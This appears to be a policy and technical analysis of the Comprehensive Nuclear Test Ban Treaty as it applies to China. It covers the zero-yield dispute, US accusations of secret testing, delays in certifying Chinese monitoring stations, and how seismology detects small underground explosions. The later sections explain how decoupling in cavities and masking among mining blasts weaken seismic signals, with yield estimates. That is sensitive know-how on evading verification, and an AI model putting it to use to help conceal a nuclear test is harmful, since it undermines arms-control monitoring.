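The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, which makes all four possible obligations harder to apply to very small tests. Goldblat (1997) traces the negotiators' dispute over hydronuclear experiments to this omission. According to the official analysis sent to the Senate with the treaty in 1997, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, American negotiators thought a definition unnecessary and probably problematic. They wanted to continue laser fusion, subcritical experiments and other work that releases some nuclear energy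 without, in their view, causing an explosion.

China first asked for a stricter ban than the one it got. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States wanted the five nuclear powers to allow one another tests of up to 4 lb (1.8 kg) of TNT equivalent. China feared it lacked the technology for such experiments and insisted on banning any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy". Kurosawa's *Basic Obligations of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1998) gives a different account, in which all five were at first ready to accept that hydronuclear tests were not explosions. But the 1994 and 1995 drafts that Kurosawa reprints support the Acronym Institute's version, because they contain the phrase about releasing nuclear energy, in brackets to show that the negotiators had not agreed on it.

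China's proposed wording would have banned even subcritical experiments. In March 1996, China dropped that wording and accepted a looser text that banned only explosions. Its earlier position makes it unlikely that China was trying to keep a right to small tests, but does not show exactly where China thought the new limit lay. According to Kurosawa, France accepted zero yield on 10 August 1995, the United States on 11 August, Britain on 14 September, and Russia formally in April 1996. He gives no date for China.

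The United States nevertheless says that all five powers share the zero-yield standard. Hersman disagreed in 2020, calling the standard "neither internationally agreed nor legally binding". The 2016 joint statement does not settle the dispute, because it repeats the treaty's words, "any other nuclear explosion", without defining them. When Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian rejected the American accusation in February 2026, he appealed, according to Liang, to the moratorium and to "the global consensus on the ban on nuclear testing", but he did not say how small an explosion the ban covers.

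*Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) accepts the American account of what the negotiators agreed, but still recommends that China, Russia and the United States confirm that they follow the zero-yield standard and discuss how each interprets its moratorium. Rusten would have less reason to recommend this if China had already given a clear public definition. China probably did accept zero yield, but the evidence is its conduct in the negotiations and what others say it understood. An explicit Chinese statement that the ban covers every supercritical experiment would be much stronger evidence.

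### A three-ton experiment

Suppose Chinese scientists at Lop Nur compress plutonium until the chain reaction briefly sustains itself and releases as much energy as three tons of TNT. That yield is tiny for a nuclear weapon, but more than a thousand times the 4 lb that the United States once wanted to permit. If the treaty were in force, the experiment would violate Article I under the zero-yield standard.

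As things stand, the strongest legal objection to the experiment would rest on China's signature. China declared in 2016 that any nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose, so its lawyers would have to argue that the experiment was not an explosion. If it had taken place inside a sealed chamber, they might borrow the argument the United States made in 1975 that laser fusion in tiny fuel pellets did not involve a nuclear explosive device, partly because a vessel would contain the energy without being destroyed. But that argument concerned laboratory pellets, not plutonium compressed as in a weapon. China would also have to explain why it had once wanted to ban any test that released nuclear energy. If Article 18 is customary law, the experiment would very probably breach China's duty as a signatory.

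China would also have broken its moratorium, unless it had always understood "nuclear test" to mean something larger. Breaking the moratorium would damage China's credibility but give other states no separate legal claim. China would not have broken its duties to the CTBTO, which concern funding and preparations for verification. Its delegates could keep their seats in Vienna, and its stations could go on sending data, perhaps including a recording of the experiment.

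Customary law would be the weakest basis for arguing that China must refrain from very small nuclear tests. Even if decades of restraint had produced a rule against ordinary nuclear tests, a rule against experiments with yields of a few tons would be hard to prove, because nobody knows how consistently states refrain from them. The United States has accused Russia of conducting supercritical experiments, for example, and outsiders cannot easily check.

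### What the United States says China violated

Before 2026, American officials worded their claims about Chinese testing carefully. In an August 2019 report, the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but it did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. In April 2020 it raised concerns about China's "adherence" to the zero-yield standard. Hersman explains that the department distinguishes breaches of legal obligations from failures to adhere to political commitments, and that most of its findings on Chinese testing were only concerns, meaning that it could not conclude that either had occurred.

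Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, went further in a February 2026 speech, alleging that China's army had hidden its nuclear explosions because it recognised that they "violate test ban commitments". Liang describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory, while Mukhatzhanova and Alvira describe it as an accusation that China had violated its testing moratorium. "Commitments" could mean either, and the United States has a reason to leave it vague, because invoking the signatory's duty against China would make it harder to deny that the same duty limits American testing.

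DiNanno's claim about concealment would matter legally if a court asked whether China meant to undermine the treaty. An army that hid a test because it thought the test was forbidden would look worse than one that had misunderstood the limit. But China might also hide a test to avoid political damage from breaking its moratorium, so secrecy would not prove that it thought the test was illegal.

DiNanno also accused China of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Preparing for a test would be lawful even if the treaty were in force. Sweden had proposed banning preparations, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Australia objected that such a ban would be hard to define and verify. The United States also wanted to be able to resume testing if it withdrew. China can therefore dig tunnels at Lop Nur without breaching the test ban, although other governments may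 ask what the tunnels are for or take the matter to the Security Council.

No state can breach the treaty itself before it enters into force. The legal disagreement is about what signatories owe in the meantime. Kurosawa and Rusten both hold that signing creates a legal obligation. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), backed by campaign groups, says that this obligation already forbids all signatories to test. Hersman finds it "difficult to consider these actions in a compliance context" while the treaty is not in force. Carlson thinks the legal argument against testing is substantial but uncertain, particularly for the United States. The argument is stronger against China, which joined the Vienna Convention without objecting to Article 18 and still says it supports the test ban. If China did set off a nuclear explosion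 in June 2020, it most likely broke international law, even though it had not ratified the treaty.

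## How China's monitoring stations were certified and connected

China's monitoring stations are the best evidence that it accepts outside checks on the test ban, but they took a long time to start sending data. No Chinese station was connected to the data centre in Vienna before 2013, and by August 2026 the CTBTO had certified only six of China's twelve facilities. These delays count against China only if China caused them. The CTBTO controls some of the steps for adding a station to the network, while the host government or the station's operator controls others.

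### How a station joins the network

The treaty lists the location of every station. A host can propose a different site, but the Preparatory Commission has to approve it. None of China's facilities is in Xinjiang, the region that contains Lop Nur. Negotiators agreed on the list in 1996, so the absence of a station there does not mean that China later refused to host one.

Work on a station begins with a site survey. The CTBTO needs a government's consent to send people or equipment into its country, so the host largely decides when the survey takes place. The next step is installation, which the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) uses to mean all the work needed before a station can send data to Vienna, including preparing the site, building on it and fitting the equipment. In China, the Institute of Geophysics of the state seismological bureau worked with the CTBTO to establish the two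 primary seismic stations.

The station then enters a testing phase, in which it sends data to Vienna and the secretariat checks its performance against the technical specifications. These include authentication, which confirms that the data came from the station and were not altered on the way. If the station passes, the CTBTO certifies it. The CTBTO alone makes this decision, but it can assess the station only if the host keeps it running and allows it to send data. A fully equipped station may lack a certificate because it has technical faults or because its host has not allowed the testing to go ahead.

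After certification, the CTBTO pays many operators a fixed sum under a post-certification contract to run and maintain their stations and report on the work every month. It spent about $19.6 million on such work at 181 facilities in 2019, an average of about $108,000 each. For auxiliary seismic stations, however, the hosts pay for operation and maintenance, and the CTBTO pays only for authenticating and transmitting the data. These stations supply data on request from the data centre, whereas primary stations send it continuously.

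China's two primary stations are arrays, each a group of nine instruments that together pick up weaker signals than one instrument could. According to CTBTO's *2017* (2017), a news item about that year's certifications, a recording facility at each station collects the data from all nine instruments, and the national data centre in Beijing relays them to Vienna. The arrangement is not unique to China, since the CTBTO says eight signatories manage part of the communications network themselves. But it means the Chinese government could cut off both stations from one place. Falsifying the data there should be much harder, because authentication is designed to reveal any change.

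Civilian bodies run the radionuclide stations: disease control authorities in Beijing and Lanzhou, and a provincial radiation monitoring centre in Guangzhou. The armed forces also seem to have a say. In 2016 and 2018, Lassina Zerbo, who headed the CTBTO from 2013 to 2021, discussed the stations with generals from the equipment development department of the Central Military Commission, China's top military body. At a 2016 meeting he thanked his Chinese partners for their cooperation over the years. The stations' operators therefore probably do not decide whether the data goes to Vienna.

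A station's certificate can also lapse in practice when its operator replaces major equipment. The CTBTO then has to revalidate the station by checking again that it meets the specifications.

### From no data to five certificates

Some of China's equipment was working long before China connected it to Vienna. In 2011 the radionuclide station in Lanzhou detected radioactivity from the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, and its operator later said the readings had helped inform local people. The station may not yet have met all of the CTBTO's specifications, but a lack of working instruments cannot fully explain why Vienna had no data from it.

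The breakthrough came in August 2013, when Zerbo visited China within days of taking office. Physics Today's *China agrees to participate in nuclear test ban data sharing* (2013) reported that China agreed to provide data from ten sites, three of them radionuclide stations. North Korea had tested a weapon that February, and the United States and its allies had struggled to detect the radioactive xenon that could have shown whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium. Better coverage from China would help them monitor the next test. Nobody took the agreement as a sign that China was about to ratify the treaty.

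The managers of the Chinese stations received technical training in September 2013, and data began to arrive on 1 January 2014, less than five months after Zerbo's visit. The stations could hardly have begun sending data so soon if they had still needed extensive building work, so the main obstacle before 2013 was probably the lack of a decision in Beijing. CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014) quotes Zerbo urging other countries with "unresolved issues" over their stations to follow China's example.

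Certification took nearly three more years. The CTBTO certified its first Chinese station, RN21 in Lanzhou, on 16 December 2016, three months after China had supported a Security Council resolution backing the test ban. According to CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016), five other stations were regularly sending data by then, making at most six, compared with the ten sites China had agreed to in 2013. General Feng Danyu of the equipment development department said that the certification showed the outside world China's positive attitude to the treaty. His remark suggests that the military saw the certificate partly as a diplomatic signal. If so, politics may have influenced its timing.

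Four more stations received certificates within a year: the radionuclide station in Guangzhou on 13 September 2017, the seismic arrays in Hailar and Lanzhou on 27 November, and the radionuclide station in Beijing on 8 December. The CTBTO said these stations filled important gaps in its coverage of the region.

Zerbo returned at the end of January 2018 to mark the occasion. The CTBTO's *Remarkable progress*, an account of the visit, reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, committed China to further certifications. But the CTBTO did not certify the next station, an infrasound station in Kunming, until the second half of 2025. In January 2014, it had expected that station to be installed the same year.

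On 24 October 2025 the CTBTO's current head, Robert Floyd, presented the Kunming certificate in Beijing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that, at the China Earthquake Networks Center, he and the ministry's arms control director also launched the certification of two auxiliary seismic stations, AS22 and AS23. Ten months later, the CTBTO's *Country Profiles* still listed both as installed but not certified. The table below combines the statuses in that list with the certification dates.

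| Code | Place | Type | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS12 | Hailar | Primary seismic | Certified 27 November 2017 |
| PS13 | Lanzhou | Primary seismic | Certified 27 November 2017 |
| AS20 | Baijiatuan, Beijing | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| AS21 | Kunming | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| AS22 | Sheshan, Shanghai | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification launched October 2025 |
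| AS23 | Xi'an | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification launched October 2025 |
| IS15 | Beijing | Infrasound | Under construction |
| IS16 | Kunming | Infrasound | Certified 2025 |
| RN20 | Beijing | Radionuclide | Certified 8 December 2017 |
| RN21 | Lanzhou | Radionuclide | Certified 16 December 2016 |
| RN22 | Guangzhou | Radionuclide | Certified 13 September 2017 |
| RL6 | Beijing | Radionuclide laboratory | Planned |

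China is well behind the rest of the network. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, or 91 per cent, not counting laboratories. On the same basis, it had certified six of China's eleven stations, or 55 per cent. The other five made up almost a fifth of the 28 stations worldwide that were not yet certified.

The shortfall varies by type of station. All five of China's primary seismic and radionuclide stations have certificates, compared with 91 per cent of such stations worldwide. These two types matter most for detecting an underground test and showing that it was nuclear. China is furthest behind with its auxiliary seismic stations, none of which has a certificate, although 110 of the 120 planned worldwide do. At the end of 2025, only seven auxiliary stations in the world had all their equipment but no certificate, and four of those were almost certainly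 China's. The table also omits at least one important part of China's record, the certification of equipment to detect noble gases. The plan calls for this equipment at two of the radionuclide stations, and the CTBTO certifies it separately.

### The interruption of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 all five Chinese stations certified by then stopped sending data to Vienna, and they did not resume until August 2019, more than a year later. The American government and the CTBTO agree that this happened but give different reasons for it.

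In April 2020 the State Department accused China of frequently blocking data from its stations, even after the CTBTO had certified them. It treated this as part of a wider lack of openness about nuclear testing, and said it could not rule out Chinese activities at Lop Nur that went beyond what the moratorium allows, as the United States interprets it. But it acknowledged other, more plausible reasons for withholding the data. News stories about the accusation tended to leave this out.

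The CTBTO replied almost at once. A spokeswoman said in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* that transmission had stopped after the stations were tested and certified, while the CTBTO negotiated post-certification contracts with the Chinese operators. The negotiations ended in August 2019, and all five stations began sending data again.

The contracts explain the timing better than an attempt to hide a test does, because the data flow resumed in the same month that the negotiations ended. They also explain why all five stations stopped, including a radionuclide station in Guangzhou, on the far side of the country from Lop Nur. A government that wanted to hide a small test would have gained little by switching that station off, and would have drawn attention to itself while foreign stations, including one in neighbouring Kazakhstan, kept recording.

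The accusation also came late. The data stopped in 2018, the same year as the probable tests or experiments that the State Department (2019) alleged. If American officials had thought the two were connected, the department's August 2019 report would have been the obvious place to mention the stations, but its public text on China does not mention them, although a classified version may have.

The word "frequently" is hard to assess from public evidence. The State Department described only one interruption in any detail, the long one that ended in August 2019, and the CTBTO's explanation covers only that one. The department also dated the certifications to 2018, although the CTBTO issued the last of them in December 2017. This small mistake makes the interruption seem to have started sooner after the certifications than it did.

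However, the CTBTO's account does not explain why the operators had to stop sending data while they negotiated. The radionuclide station in Lanzhou was certified in December 2016 and, going by the spokeswoman's account, kept sending data until 2018, so a station could evidently operate for a while after certification without a new contract. The money at stake was probably small. At the 2019 average, five stations would have cost about $540,000 a year, although seismic arrays may cost more than average. A dispute lasting more than a year suggests that the two sides disagreed about something besides the price, or that nobody in China was in a hurry to settle.

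In *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, Daryl Kimball (2020) of the Arms Control Association called the interruptions part of the normal process of certifying stations. That goes further than the spokeswoman did, because the stations were already certified when the data stopped. His claim would be more convincing if other hosts had also cut off every certified station during contract talks, but he gave no examples.

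Both accounts could be partly right. Chinese officials may have held back the data to get better terms in a negotiation rather than to hide a test. No public evidence shows this, and a bureaucratic delay in the contracts would have looked much the same from outside. In either case, China broke no clear legal duty, since the Security Council had only encouraged hosts to send data and the operators had not yet signed the contracts that would have committed them to regular service.

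The episode does show how much the network depends on its hosts' consent. For more than a year, the CTBTO could not use stations it had already tested and approved, because there was no contract. Some of them had also gone unused before 2014 because a political decision had not been made.

### What American officials said later

The State Department soon dropped the accusation from its public reports. According to Bugos and Masterson's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (2021), the department still criticized China's "lack of transparency" in its 2021 report but no longer mentioned interference with the stations. The State Department (2023) found no new issue with any country's testing moratorium and expressed only a general concern about openness in China and Russia. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes similar wording from the 2024 report.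 The department again found no new issues in its April 2025 report, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

The department did not formally withdraw the accusation, and its later reports refer readers to earlier ones for background, so the claim still circulates. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a February 2026 paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, cites the 2020 report for the claim that China blocks access to its seismic sensors.

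That same month, the American official Christopher Yeaw made the separate complaint that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its own test site in Nevada, Newsday reported. Stations that close would record much smaller events than distant ones can. But the treaty does not assign China a station near Lop Nur, so allowing one would be an extra measure of openness, and China could refuse and still build every station on the treaty's list.

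### How well the data have flowed since

In April 2020 the CTBTO's spokeswoman said there had been virtually no interruption in Chinese data since September 2019. The stations were therefore back in service ten months before the June 2020 event, so the long stoppage could not have helped to hide it.

The usual measure of reliability is data availability, the share of expected data that reaches Vienna in usable form. Across the whole network in 2024, it averaged 87.8 per cent for certified primary seismic stations and 97.5 per cent for infrasound stations. Radionuclide stations averaged 95.5 per cent for airborne particles and 87.3 per cent for noble gases. An average primary seismic station lost data equivalent to about 44 days of the year. By that standard, an occasional fault in China would be ordinary, but the loss of every certified station for more than a year was not. The averages do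 not show whether Chinese stations are now more or less reliable than others.

Most of China's certified stations needed work in 2025. The CTBTO was replacing equipment at both seismic arrays, in Hailar and Lanzhou, and will have to revalidate them afterwards. It also visited the radionuclide stations in Lanzhou and Guangzhou for maintenance or repairs. The Guangzhou station needed an urgent purchase because it had stopped working or was at risk of doing so.

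These problems do not suggest that China was obstructing the network. Equipment at many stations is reaching the end of its life, and the CTBTO worked on 62 replacement projects worldwide that year. It made similar urgent purchases for stations in Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand, all of which have ratified the treaty. The Chinese authorities also let the CTBTO maintain stations on their territory, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted the network to fail.

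### What the missing facility agreement means

China has not concluded a facility agreement with the CTBTO. Such an agreement sets the terms for surveying sites, installing and upgrading equipment, certifying stations and running them afterwards. It also gives the CTBTO the privileges of an international organisation, including exemption from taxes and customs duties. The host country may have to change its laws or regulations to grant these privileges.

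Without an agreement, replacement parts can sit in customs and the CTBTO may have to pay duty on them. The CTBTO has said that the lack of agreements sometimes causes "major delays" in keeping certified stations running, which reduces the data they provide. The network relies on constant deliveries, with 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025. The CTBTO has not said publicly that customs problems have held up repairs in China, but the risk is real because China hosts many stations and work is under way on its seismic arrays.

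The missing agreement may also have made the negotiations of 2018 and 2019 harder. A facility agreement normally covers how stations are run after certification, so without one, the operators' contracts could have had more to settle. These contracts are with operators such as Beijing's disease control centre, whereas a facility agreement would give the CTBTO a legal claim on the Chinese state itself if a station stopped cooperating.

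Of the 89 countries that host facilities, 39, including China, had not signed an agreement or a similar arrangement by the end of 2025. Eight of the 50 that had been signed were not yet in force, and the number of signatures had risen by only one since 2019. Indonesia ratified the treaty in 2012, but its agreement did not enter into force until 2025. The lack of an agreement is therefore weak evidence that China is politically reluctant. It would be stronger evidence if China had rejected terms that comparable countries accepted, but neither side has published an account of any negotiations.

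### Reluctance, engineering or contracts

In a review of 2021, Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, listed other countries that had fallen behind in establishing stations. Egypt and Iran had signed the treaty, while India, North Korea, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia had not. All except Saudi Arabia are Annex 2 states that have not ratified it. States that resist the treaty politically are often also slow to establish stations.

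A late station alone does not show that a government is reluctant, though. France ratified the treaty in 1998 but did not finish installing one of its infrasound stations until 2019. The CTBTO certified a station in Niger the same year. Many sites are remote, and some hosts have little money for them. Two Indonesian auxiliary stations were out of service until 2025, when an effort partly funded by foreign donors got them working again.

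China has fewer practical excuses than most of these countries. Its stations are in or near cities or at established observatories, it has a large seismological service, and it can easily afford to run four auxiliary stations. The CTBTO's description of the network in January 2014 implies that these four were already complete. If so, they have had their equipment for more than twelve years without being certified. Technical faults could explain a delay of a year or two, or a problem at one station, but probably not such a long delay at all four.

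Political reluctance was probably the main cause of delay before 2013, since the data began to flow quickly once China agreed to send them. The interruption of 2018 and 2019 was mainly contractual, although the contract talks may have taken so long because the Chinese government gave them little priority. The gap between the fifth certificate in 2017 and the sixth in 2025 is harder to explain. China's strict border controls during the pandemic would have made visits by foreign engineers difficult from 2020 to 2022, but they cannot explain the two years before that or the two and a half years after.

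Progress has also tended to coincide with visits by the CTBTO's head, in August 2013, December 2016 and October 2025. This is partly presentation, since officials like to schedule ceremonies for important guests. The 2013 visit is the exception, because China made a new commitment and acted on it within months. During the January 2018 visit, Wang promised more certifications, but instead the existing stations stopped transmitting data later that year.

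The two auxiliary stations in Shanghai and Xi'an should provide better evidence of what caused the earlier delay. Their certification formally began in October 2025, so China has now publicly given its political approval. If the CTBTO certifies them soon and the stations in Beijing and Kunming follow, the delay will look like the result of a decision the Chinese government had put off. If all four remain uncertified for years, the CTBTO could help settle the question by publishing whether they failed its tests or never completed them.

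## How small underground explosions are detected and how decoupling weakens the signal

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards and sends seismic waves through the earth. The fastest are P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at a little over half the speed. Seismologists looking for a secret test have to pick these waves out of the background noise, work out where they came from, decide whether an explosion or an earthquake produced them, and estimate the size of the event. A recording may be good enough for one of these steps but too poor for the next.

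### Picking a signal out of the noise

Wind, traffic and ocean waves constantly shake the ground. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a seismology manual chapter written mostly by the organisation's staff, describes how the data centre in Vienna finds a signal in this noise. The centre's software averages the strength of the ground motion over about one second and divides that by the average over about a minute. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, typically between 3.5 and 6 at a station with a single instrument, the software records a possible detection.

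The software repeats the comparison with several filters, because signals and noise are strongest at different frequencies. In an example from GERES, an array in Germany, a signal reached a ratio of 7.5 with a filter for 1 to 3 hertz. With a filter for 2.4 to 4 hertz, the ratio was only 3.0, below the threshold of 4.0, so the software would have missed the signal with that filter alone.

Arrays help because a wave reaches each of their instruments at a slightly different time. Software shifts the recordings so the wave lines up, then adds them together. The signal grows, while much of the noise cancels out because it differs between instruments. With *N* instruments, the ratio of signal to noise improves by up to √*N*, so the nine instruments in each of China's two primary arrays could improve it up to threefold. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*,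 notes that the gain is smaller in practice, partly because the recordings never line up perfectly. The delays between instruments also show roughly which direction the wave came from.

### Why one station is not enough

Locating an event means finding its latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin, and the arrival time of one P wave is not enough to determine all four. A single array can still produce a rough location, because the gap between the P and S waves grows with distance and the delays across the array give a bearing. The data centre uses such estimates as a starting point, but Coyne and colleagues warn that biases in the bearings can put an event far from its true position. An error of five degrees moves an event 700 km away by about 60 km. A single station also usually provides little information about depth, which matters because a depth of tens of kilometres would rule out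 an explosion.

With several stations, the software can start from a trial location and calculate when the waves should have reached each of them. It then adjusts the location, depth and time to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ [(observed arrival − predicted arrival) / expected error]²

The centre can add bearings to the calculation in the same way. The expected error includes the uncertainty in timing the wave, which it puts at between 0.12 and 1.07 seconds after an analyst has reviewed the signal. A P wave in the uppermost mantle travels about 8 km per second, so even a small timing error matters. Errors in the assumed wave speed add to the uncertainty.

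Agreement between stations also guards against false alarms. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017), a study of North Korea's test site, allowed for one false detection every ten minutes at each station. At that rate, the chance that a second station has a false detection within one second of the time expected for an event at a given place is about 1 in 300. If the stations' errors are independent, the chance that three stations besides the first all do so is about 1 in 27 million.

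The data centre therefore requires several stations to support an event, and it scores their evidence in points. An array that times a P wave and measures its direction and speed across the array contributes 1.8 points. Two arrays give 3.6 points, just above the 3.55 needed for the automatic lists. The bulletin that analysts review requires 4.6 points, which in practice means at least three primary stations. Auxiliary stations help refine the location but add no points. A small explosion could appear clearly at two primary stations and still be missing from the reviewed bulletin.

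### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and so produces relatively strong P waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively strong S waves. For larger events, the data centre compares a magnitude based on P waves with one based on surface waves, which are weaker for an explosion than for an earthquake with the same P-wave magnitude. Small events often produce surface waves too weak to measure, so analysts compare the P and S waves recorded at stations within several hundred kilometres, especially at high frequencies.

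Kitov and Rozhkov tested this method on North Korea's six nuclear tests and six aftershocks, using stations roughly 370 to 440 km away. The ratios of the two groups differed by 20 standard deviations or more, but they warn against applying the result directly to ordinary earthquakes in the same area. The smallest of the six tests had a magnitude of about 4.1, so the study does not show how well the method would work on a much weaker explosion, whose S waves might be too faint to distinguish from the noise.

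Analysts can also compare an event's whole recording with those of earlier events. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) did this for a magnitude 4.8 event close to the Chinese test site and found that it looked more like previous earthquakes in the region than past nuclear tests. The comparison was far easier than it would be for a magnitude 2.75 event, which would move the ground less than a hundredth as much.

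None of these methods can tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of similar size and design. Mines usually fire their charges in a rapid sequence, which leaves a recognisable pattern, but a state could set off a single large chemical charge, or claim that it had. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) points out that a government could in theory pass off a small nuclear explosion as conventional if no detectable radioactive gas leaked out.

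Radioactive particles and gases can confirm that an explosion was nuclear if they reach a station, because their mixture differs from what reactors and reprocessing plants release. They are less useful for determining the time and place, since a station measures airborne particles only once a day and noble gases once or twice, whereas seismic waves show when an explosion happened to within seconds. The strongest evidence would therefore be a well-located explosion together with fission products that the wind could have carried from the same place.

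### From magnitude to yield

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a tenfold difference in the amplitude of the waves. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula that earlier researchers derived mainly from nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan:

*m*b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m*b is the magnitude based on P waves and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The formula applies to explosions in close contact with hard rock, which seismologists call fully coupled. An explosion of one kiloton has a magnitude of 4.45. To estimate the yield from the magnitude, one turns the formula round:

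*Y* = 10^((*m*b − 4.45) / 0.75)

The disputed event of June 2020 had a reported magnitude of 2.75. This gives an exponent of −2.27 and a yield of 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons.

The estimated yield depends heavily on the rock. For the American test site in Nevada, Khalturin and colleagues give *m*b = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*, so the same magnitude corresponds to a yield of 36 tons. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, estimated "perhaps tens of tons", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). His estimate is closer to the Nevada result, even before any allowance for decoupling.

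Applying either formula to such a small explosion is risky because researchers worked out the relationship mostly from much larger ones. The Semipalatinsk nuclear tests in Khalturin and colleagues' data had yields of at least 230 tons, more than 40 times the 5 tons calculated above. At small yields, differences in depth or the condition of the surrounding rock can change the signal considerably. *Sensitivity of seismically cued antineutrino detectors to nuclear explosions* (2017) names uncertainties about depth and geology as the main limits on seismic yield estimates.

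Three chemical explosions that American and Soviet scientists set off in Kazakhstan in 1987 show how far off the formula can be. Two used 9 tons of explosive each and had magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, for which the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 14 and 16 tons. The third used 20 tons but broke through to the surface, and its magnitude was only 2.7, for which the formula gives less than 5 tons. The measured magnitude may also be wrong, especially if only a few stations recorded the event. An error of 0.3 changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5.

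The way miners set off their charges makes an even bigger difference. Khalturin and colleagues found that ordinary mining and construction blasts were usually 1.5 to 2 magnitude units smaller than the same amount of explosive could produce under the best conditions. By their figures, a mine might need 300 to 1,400 tons of explosive to reach magnitude 2.75.

Seismologists are still refining these relationships. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, derived a new one that allows for errors in both the magnitudes and the announced yields. Peacock left out explosions in cavities, which produce much weaker signals for their size.

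### How decoupling works

An ordinary underground test crushes and cracks the surrounding rock and sends out a strong shock wave. A decoupled test takes place in a large underground cavity, where the energy spreads through the open space before it reaches the walls. This lowers the pressure on the rock, so less of the energy becomes seismic waves. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) calls a test fully decoupled if the rock stays within its elastic limit, meaning that it springs back instead of breaking. Even a fully decoupled test produces some seismic waves.

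The United States measured the effect in 1966 with a small nuclear explosion called Sterling, in a salt cavity left by an earlier nuclear test. The usual estimate of its decoupling factor is about 70. The Soviet Union also tried the method with a nuclear explosion at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. Kitov writes that the cavity hid this test from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union, but it was probably less well hidden than he suggests, because other seismologists have used foreign recordings to estimate its magnitude at about 4. Soviet chemical explosions in less favourably shaped cavities had decoupling factors of about 5 to 10.

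One way to apply such a factor is to assume that the apparent yield is the true yield divided by the factor, so that a 70-ton explosion with a factor of 70 looks like a one-ton explosion. The 5 tons calculated for magnitude 2.75 then becomes some 30 to 55 tons with a factor of 5 to 10, and about 380 tons with a factor of 70. The other way is to assume that the factor divides the amplitude of the waves. One then adds the logarithm of the factor to the magnitude before calculating the yield, which gives much larger yields.

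| Decoupling factor | Yield if the factor divides apparent yield | Yield if the factor divides amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully coupled) | 5 tons | 5 tons |
| 5 | 27 tons | 46 tons |
| 10 | 54 tons | 117 tons |
| 70 | 380 tons | 1,600 tons |

Khalturin and colleagues estimate that a fully decoupled 5-kiloton test would have a magnitude between 3 and 3.5. With a decoupling factor of 70, the magnitude is 3.1 if the factor divides the amplitude and 3.6 if it divides the apparent yield. Their range fits the amplitude calculation better, so the 380-ton figure is not a firm upper limit. But a factor of 70 may be too high for Lop Nur, because it assumes that Chinese engineers could achieve the same decoupling in the local rock as the Americans did in salt.

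Analysts cannot tell from the magnitude alone which row of the table applies. In principle, they could estimate the true yield by counting antineutrinos, particles which nuclear fission releases and which pass through rock whether or not there is a cavity. *Sensitivity of seismically cued antineutrino detectors to nuclear explosions* suggests that a mismatch between this estimate and the seismic yield could reveal decoupling, but the monitoring network has no antineutrino detectors.

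Decoupling also does not stop radioactive gas from leaking. Kitov argues that material from a decoupled test could seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test even if no seismic station recorded it. The gas would still have to reach a sampler in detectable amounts. In 2012 the National Research Council judged that, apart from testing below the detection threshold, the only evasion methods that deserved serious discussion were decoupling and hiding a test among mining blasts. It also found that better monitoring had made evasion harder over the previous decade.

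### How small an explosion the network can detect

According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. That is better than the one-kiloton benchmark the negotiators used to compare possible designs. A fully coupled 500-tonne explosion has a magnitude of about 4.2 by the Semipalatinsk formula. With a decoupling factor of 70, its seismic signal would look like that of a fully coupled explosion of about 7 tonnes or less, so the 500-tonne threshold cannot apply to well-decoupled tests.

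The network can detect much smaller events where there are good stations nearby. *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016) explains that even the best arrays cannot record events of magnitude 2 to 2.5 from thousands of kilometres away, but stations within several hundred kilometres sometimes can. After North Korea's last test, the data centre's reviewed bulletin included an aftershock of magnitude 3.4. A fully coupled explosion of that magnitude in hard rock would have a yield of about 40 tons.

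A monitoring network can detect some events of a given size and miss others. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly regular proportion, so a shortage of small events in a catalogue suggests that some are missing. Kitov applied this test to more than 5,000 events that the data centre had located between 2003 and 2025 in a wide region that includes Lop Nur. He found that the catalogue was complete only above a magnitude of about 4.0, and that the centre had missed many real events below that level. A magnitude of 4.0 corresponds to a fully coupled explosion of some 250 tons in hard rock.

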